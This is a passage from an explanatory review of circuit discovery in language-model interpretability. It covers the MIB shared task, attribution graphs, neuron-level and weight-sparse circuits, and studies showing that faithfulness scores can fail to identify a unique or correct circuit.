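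Later that year, researchers entered new methods in a shared task built on MIB, summarised in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025). One team combined the scores of EAP, two versions of EAP-IG and a mask method. On a measure that gives circuits higher scores for promoting the right answer, the combination scored 2.43 on IOI in GPT-2, against 1.85 for EAP-IG alone. Another team discarded edges whose scores changed sign between samples of the data. This often brought circuits closer to the full model, but on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1 8B the distance from the full model was 0.45, against 0.14 for EAP-IG. Arad and colleagues found no clear winner.

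Only one team entered the causal-variable track. It raised the score for a city's continent in Llama-3.1 8B from 75 to 84 by adding non-linear steps to DAS. Arad and colleagues caution that non-linear methods can be flexible enough to find variables that the model doesn't use.

### Attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) used transcoders instead of SAEs. An SAE breaks an activation into features but doesn't explain the computation that produced it. A transcoder learns to predict an MLP's output from its input, using a small number of active features. Their transcoders were cross-layer, meaning that a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. They trained these transcoders on an 18-layer model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, with up to 30 million features.

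When the largest transcoder replaced all the MLPs in the 18-layer model, the top prediction stayed the same on 50% of test prompts. That is impressive for such a large change, but too low to use the replacement in place of the original model. Ameisen and colleagues therefore add error nodes, which make its output match the original model's exactly on one chosen prompt, and hold the attention patterns fixed. The interactions between features are then linear, so the edges into a feature add up to its input. The resulting attribution graph describes how the model answered a single prompt, whereas the circuits in earlier sections describe a whole task.

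For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the graph shows separate paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote their initials, and from there to the answer "DAG". Ameisen and colleagues checked such graphs by suppressing features in the real model. The influence of one feature on another in the graph correlated well with the measured effect (0.72). However, when they compared the replacement model with the real one more generally, the discrepancies grew over successive layers.

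Fixing the attention patterns also hides part of the computation. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose "(B) 1945" in a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer to a feature for text following "(b)", but it did not show how the model determined that 1945 was right. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs to explain attention patterns as well. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a software library that lets others build the graphs for openly available models. Researchers from several organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind, have published replications and extensions on Neuronpedia, a website that hosts the graphs.

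### Circuits made of neurons

Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoder features clearly outperformed neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier work had not tested neurons fairly. Ameisen and colleagues had selected neurons only by how active they were. Other studies, including Marks and colleagues', had used the individual values in an MLP's output. Arora and colleagues instead used the MLP's internal neurons, before its last step mixes them. A non-linear function acts on each of these neurons separately, which makes each more likely to develop a distinct role.

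Arora and colleagues tested this on the same four agreement tasks in Llama 3.1 8B. Circuits of internal neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs, but still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features. A better attribution method closed the remaining gap. It treats the model's non-linear steps as linear on a given prompt, and needs one backward pass instead of the ten used for integrated gradients. With this method, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness, with no SAE to train and no error nodes. The contrast Marks and colleagues found between 100 nodes and 1,500 neurons may therefore be due in large part to their choice of neurons, although Arora and colleagues did not repeat the test on Pythia-70M.

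They also examined how the model finds the capital of the state containing Dallas, a question that Anthropic had studied with transcoders. They picked out 23 neurons with especially meaningful descriptions from 257 important ones, and these 23 fell into the same six groups that Anthropic had found in a different model. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states, but suppressing or amplifying the "state" group did not change its top answer.

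A circuit with a small set of neurons is still complex. When Arora and colleagues pruned edges as well as neurons, they had to keep about 100,000 edges to pass 80% faithfulness on the agreement tasks. They concede that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### Training models to have simple circuits

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI changed the model instead of the units used to describe it. They trained small transformers on Python code and forced most weights to be zero, leaving as few as one in a thousand nonzero, so each neuron has only a few connections. Across 20 simple coding tasks, the circuits had about one sixteenth as many edges as those in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well.

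One circuit, which determines whether a string closes with a single or a double quotation mark, has just 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another detects whether it is single or double. An attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string.

Another circuit computes how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. Long lists did cause this error, both in that model and in ordinary models of similar ability. Correctly predicting behavior on new inputs supports an explanation more strongly than a high faithfulness score on the original task.

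However, weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, so Gao and colleagues don't expect the approach to reach the most capable systems. As a partial remedy, they trained sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with learned maps that translate activations between the two. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in a sparse model and translated the change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. The effect was weaker on a second task.

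## Whether a faithfulness score can identify the right circuit

Most of the methods described so far use a score to decide which parts of a model to keep or which circuit is best. It is tempting to think that with a good enough search, the score would settle which circuit the model uses. That argument depends on three claims:

1. The behaviour has one definite circuit.
2. That circuit scores better than its rivals.
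3. The search finds it reliably.

Research since 2024 has cast doubt on all three, although some of the objections have good replies.

### One behaviour, one circuit

Wang and colleagues reported a faithfulness of 87% for the hand-found IOI circuit. When Miller and colleagues re-scored it, they got anything from below 0% to above 100%, depending on how they did the ablation. The score rose when they ablated edges instead of whole heads, and fell when they ablated at every position in the text instead of only at those given in the circuit's description. The version closest to Wang and colleagues' description, with specific edges at specific positions, had a median score well above 100%, so it usually outscored the full model.

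Scores also varied widely between prompts, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual ones. Even with the method fixed, scores for the middle half of the prompts could span 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent.

Miller and colleagues examined what this means for automated search using Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer. Because people wrote the program, they know what the circuit should be. One Tracr model reads a string of characters and outputs, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are "x". Conmy and colleagues had tried ACDC and two older methods on this model, and none fully recovered the reference circuit.

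The problem was an edge from the input to an attention head. The head uses this edge only for the position of each character, which is the same in every string. Resample ablation replaces the edge's value with one from another string, which leaves the positions unchanged, so a search that uses it drops the edge. Zero ablation sets the value to zero, which erases the positions, so under zero ablation the circuit needs the edge. Conmy and colleagues had searched with resample ablation but used the zero-ablation circuit as the right answer. When Miller and colleagues used the resample-ablation circuit instead, all three methods recovered it perfectly. They had also changed the two older methods to work on edges instead of nodes, so only ACDC's improvement is due entirely to matching the ablation.

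Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation helps define the task a circuit is meant to explain. When researchers choose an ablation, they decide whether keeping track of positions belongs to the task. In IOI, researchers who use zero ablation are looking for a circuit that includes what makes the model output a name at all, while those who use mean ablation take it as given that the model will output a name and look for what determines which name. The first claim might therefore hold in a weaker form, in which a behaviour has a definite circuit once researchers have stated the prompts, the ablation and the measure.

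Even this weaker claim is doubtful. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, kept all of these fixed and still found very different circuits. They used gradient descent to learn which edges of GPT-2 small to keep, set the rest to zero, and penalised reusing edges from earlier circuits. Two of the resulting IOI circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, chose the right name every time but shared only 96 edges. Across 20 runs, the circuits averaged 99.6% accuracy and about 930 edges, but only 11 edges appeared in every circuit.

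However, such a flexible search may assemble a circuit that can do the task but isn't the one the model normally uses. For example, the smallest circuit that Chen and colleagues found has only three edges, which run from the input through the first MLP to one attention head and on to the output. It picks the right name 86.7% of the time. The head is one of the two negative name movers, which lower the score of the names they attend to. The circuit omits the inputs that determine where this head attends, so the head presumably attends to every position equally. "John" appears twice and "Mary" once, so the head would lower John's score more, and the circuit would pick "Mary". If so, the circuit gets the right answer without using most of the mechanism Wang and colleagues described.

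Accuracy is also a lenient measure, because the right name only has to score higher than the other name. Stricter requirements narrow the range of possible circuits but do not reduce it to one. Chen and colleagues tried another method that learns which edges to keep, and measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of shared edges divided by the number of edges in at least one of them. The two least similar IOI circuits had an overlap of 6% when circuits only had to get the task right, and 34% when they had to match the model's full predictions. The researchers also ran ACDC several times on IOI, changing only the order in which it tested the heads within each layer. The resulting circuits averaged 353 edges, of which 174 appeared every time.

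The different circuits may be versions of the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested this with 75 ACDC circuits from five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to copy a word from an earlier occurrence of a repeated sequence. The researchers drew the words from four frequency bands, plus a mixed control set, and ran ACDC on three samples of each.

In the largest model, two circuits for the same band overlapped by only 38.5% on average, and two for different bands by 36.6%. Yet the circuits were largely interchangeable. Edges that appeared in only one band's circuits improved accuracy on the other bands 81% to 97% as much as on their own band. In every model but the smallest, the edges that appeared for at least three of the five word sets recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The same tests distinguished between two different rules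 that small transformers had been trained to follow, which shows that the tests can detect a real difference. Most of the evidence comes from one simple copying task, though a smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement gave similar results. On this view, a model can have a definite mechanism even if no single list of edges defines it.

Conversely, one circuit can contain several mechanisms. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct two tasks: adding numbers, and recalling which object was in which box. The addition circuit had a faithfulness of −0.17 on the box task, and the box circuit had 0.12 on addition, so the model seems to do the two tasks differently. They then mixed the prompts and searched for a single circuit. This circuit scored 0.92 on addition, the same as the separate addition circuit,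 and 0.70 on the box task, compared with 0.60 for the separate box circuit. One cannot tell from the combined circuit's scores that it contains two mechanisms.

Rai and colleagues found signs of the same problem within single tasks. They compared 136 pairs of variants, such as IOI sentences with two people and with three, across four tasks and three models. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant. In 86, only one of the two circuits did, which could mean that one mechanism includes the other. In the remaining 7, neither did. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for recalling the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that object but 0.27 on the eighth.

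Their remedy is to let the data determine how many circuits to look for. Before the search, an algorithm groups prompts with similar attribution scores, and each group gets its own circuit. In the 7 pairs where neither circuit had transferred, the algorithm put most examples of the two variants into separate groups, although Rai and colleagues had set the number of groups. For the other pairs, the resulting circuits were not consistently more distinct than those from random groups.

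### Better circuits and better scores

Researchers who have fixed the question and have several candidate circuits still need the score to pick the best one. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, using four tasks: IOI, greater-than, docstring completion and predicting the letters of an acronym. They ran four search methods 30 times per task and compared circuits of equal size from the same method. They measured each circuit's faithfulness by KL divergence on one set of 100 prompts. On another 100, they measured how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full model or, for greater-than, a valid year. A pair is misranked if the circuit with the better faithfulness score does worse on the second set.

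| Method | Misranked, resample ablation | Average loss | Misranked, zero ablation | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.8 points | 44.1% | 4.1 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.1 points | 37.6% | 1.4 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 points | 39.9% | 1.4 points |
| Subnetwork probing on edges | 13.2% | 2.0 points | 42.9% | 11.8 points |

The loss is how many percentage points worse the higher-scoring circuit did in misranked pairs. The ablation in the table applies only to the faithfulness score. The second set of prompts always used resample ablation, so the misranking rates under zero ablation are high partly because different ablations measure different things, as Miller and colleagues point out.

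The results for resample ablation are more troubling because the score and the test used the same kind of ablation, though they are less serious than they look. Only a minority of pairs were misranked, although the rest include ties as well as correct rankings. The average loss was at most two points, or two answers out of 100 prompts. KL divergence also covers the whole set of predictions, while the test measures only the answer, so the two can differ without either being wrong. The published IOI circuit agreed with the full model 99% of the time on this test.

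Some errors were much larger. Geng and colleagues also made circuits by swapping parts in and out of known ones. Among these, the score misranked 2,879 pairs on the same four tasks under resample ablation, with a loss of at least five points in 333 of them. They did the same with small models built to contain a known mechanism. On one task, under zero ablation, some altered circuits scored better than the known circuit despite doing 61 points worse on average.

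Geng and colleagues argue that faithfulness scores can mislead because of what they call context distortion. During a faithfulness test, ablation replaces much of the input to the circuit's heads, so the heads may behave differently than they do in the intact model. A circuit can therefore score higher than a better one because its heads are less affected by the replacements.

To test this explanation, they selected 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the original signals outside the circuits, without changing the circuits. In 96 cases, they found a restoration that corrected the ranking on both sets of prompts. In 60 of the cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of excluded connections was enough.

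This is good evidence that the altered inputs contribute to the errors, but it doesn't show that they are the main cause. Geng and colleagues tried up to 50 restorations per case, and a similar search might also reverse many correct rankings. They concede that the restored signals may supply information that the circuit would not compute on its own.

The test of held-out answers also uses resample ablation, which distorts the context. A circuit can give the same answers as the model without using the same mechanism. The study therefore shows that faithfulness can conflict with another reasonable measure of behaviour, but it does not show that faithfulness ranks the true mechanism below a false one.

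Another source of misleading scores is easier to fix. Many evaluations keep every outgoing edge of a node in the circuit, including edges that the search rejected. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found that, in Pythia-1.4B, this practice raised the accuracy of the edges common to all five word sets by 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges. If researchers claim that a method found particular edges, they should test only those edges.

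### Repeated searches

The third claim is that the search reliably finds the right circuit. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample of prompts and ask how much it changes when the sample does. They tested EAP-IG on IOI, greater-than and subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B.

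They first made 100 new datasets for each task by drawing prompts from the original with replacement, so some prompts appeared several times and others not at all. The resulting circuits had an average overlap of 56%, which means that two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their edges. The average overlap was 79% with freshly generated prompts and 80% with paraphrased prompts. The 56% figure may be lower partly because repeated prompts leave fewer distinct examples in each dataset.

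Changing the settings could have a much larger effect. On the greater-than task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, one version of EAP-IG found a circuit with 28 edges. When Méloux and colleagues changed the type of ablation and took the median score across prompts instead of the sum, they got a circuit with 10 edges, only three of which were in the first. The two circuits disagreed with the full model on 20% and 19% of prompts, so faithfulness gives little reason to prefer either one.

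Some of the instability comes from the model itself. When Méloux and colleagues patched every edge exactly in GPT-2 small, an edge's effect typically varied between prompts by about half its average size. EAP's estimates varied more, often by more than their average. Better estimates would remove the added noise but not the variation in the effects themselves. That variation could arise if the model handles different prompts in different ways, as Rai and colleagues suspect.

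Many of the circuits in this study were poor. Those from the resampled datasets disagreed with the full model on 44% of prompts on average, and a search that often misses the mechanism can be expected to return different edges each time. Méloux and colleagues also caution that instability does not rule out a unique circuit, since more data or better estimates might reduce the instability. As a tentative threshold, they suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if its average overlap across resampled datasets is at least 80%. Researchers can also repeat the search and keep the edges that most runs select, which raised accuracy by about five percentage points in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*.

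A stable search could still return the wrong circuit every time, so researchers also need reliable reference circuits. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tested six that researchers had used to judge automated methods. Two were compiled with Tracr, and researchers had found the other four by hand. Each faced three strict tests:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should outperform each other about equally often.
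- **Independence:** once the circuit is removed, the performance of what remains should be unrelated to the full model's performance.
- **Minimality:** the circuit should contain no unnecessary edges.

Both compiled circuits passed all three tests. In very small transformers, a circuit for continuing repeated sequences passed independence and minimality, and the docstring circuit passed only minimality. The IOI and greater-than circuits, from GPT-2 small, failed every test.

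The hand-found IOI and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges. But Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's edges and about half of the greater-than circuit's edges with little effect on faithfulness. In its best-known result, ACDC found only about a quarter of the greater-than circuit's edges, but given this finding, some of the edges it missed were probably unnecessary.

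### What researchers conclude

None of these critics wants to abandon circuit discovery. Miller and colleagues ask researchers to describe their ablations precisely and state which task they expect the circuit to perform. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to report how stable each circuit is. Geng and colleagues call for changes to both the search and the evaluation, but they leave open how to isolate a circuit without distorting its inputs. This open problem matters for benchmarks such as MIB, which rank search methods by faithfulness. Chen and colleagues go furthest in rejecting the idea of a single circuit, but they still regard the circuits that searches find as meaningful because they see each as one of many ways the model can do the task.

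Some researchers who hope to understand neural networks completely think that every current method would score zero on the strictest tests available. They see weaker tests as useful for now, and progress as passing steadily stronger ones. Sceptics reply that backup heads and negative heads make a complete explanation hard to reach in practice. The strictest tests also require a lot of computation. Causal scrubbing, for example, treats every path from input to output separately, and Miller and colleagues point out that the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers.

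AI agents could also do the work that ACDC leaves to people, such as explaining what each part of a circuit does. Agents could produce explanations much faster than people can, but someone would still have to check whether the explanations are true. If agents relied on faithfulness alone, they could produce many high-scoring circuits that combine several mechanisms or depend on shortcuts, and checking their work would become the bottleneck.
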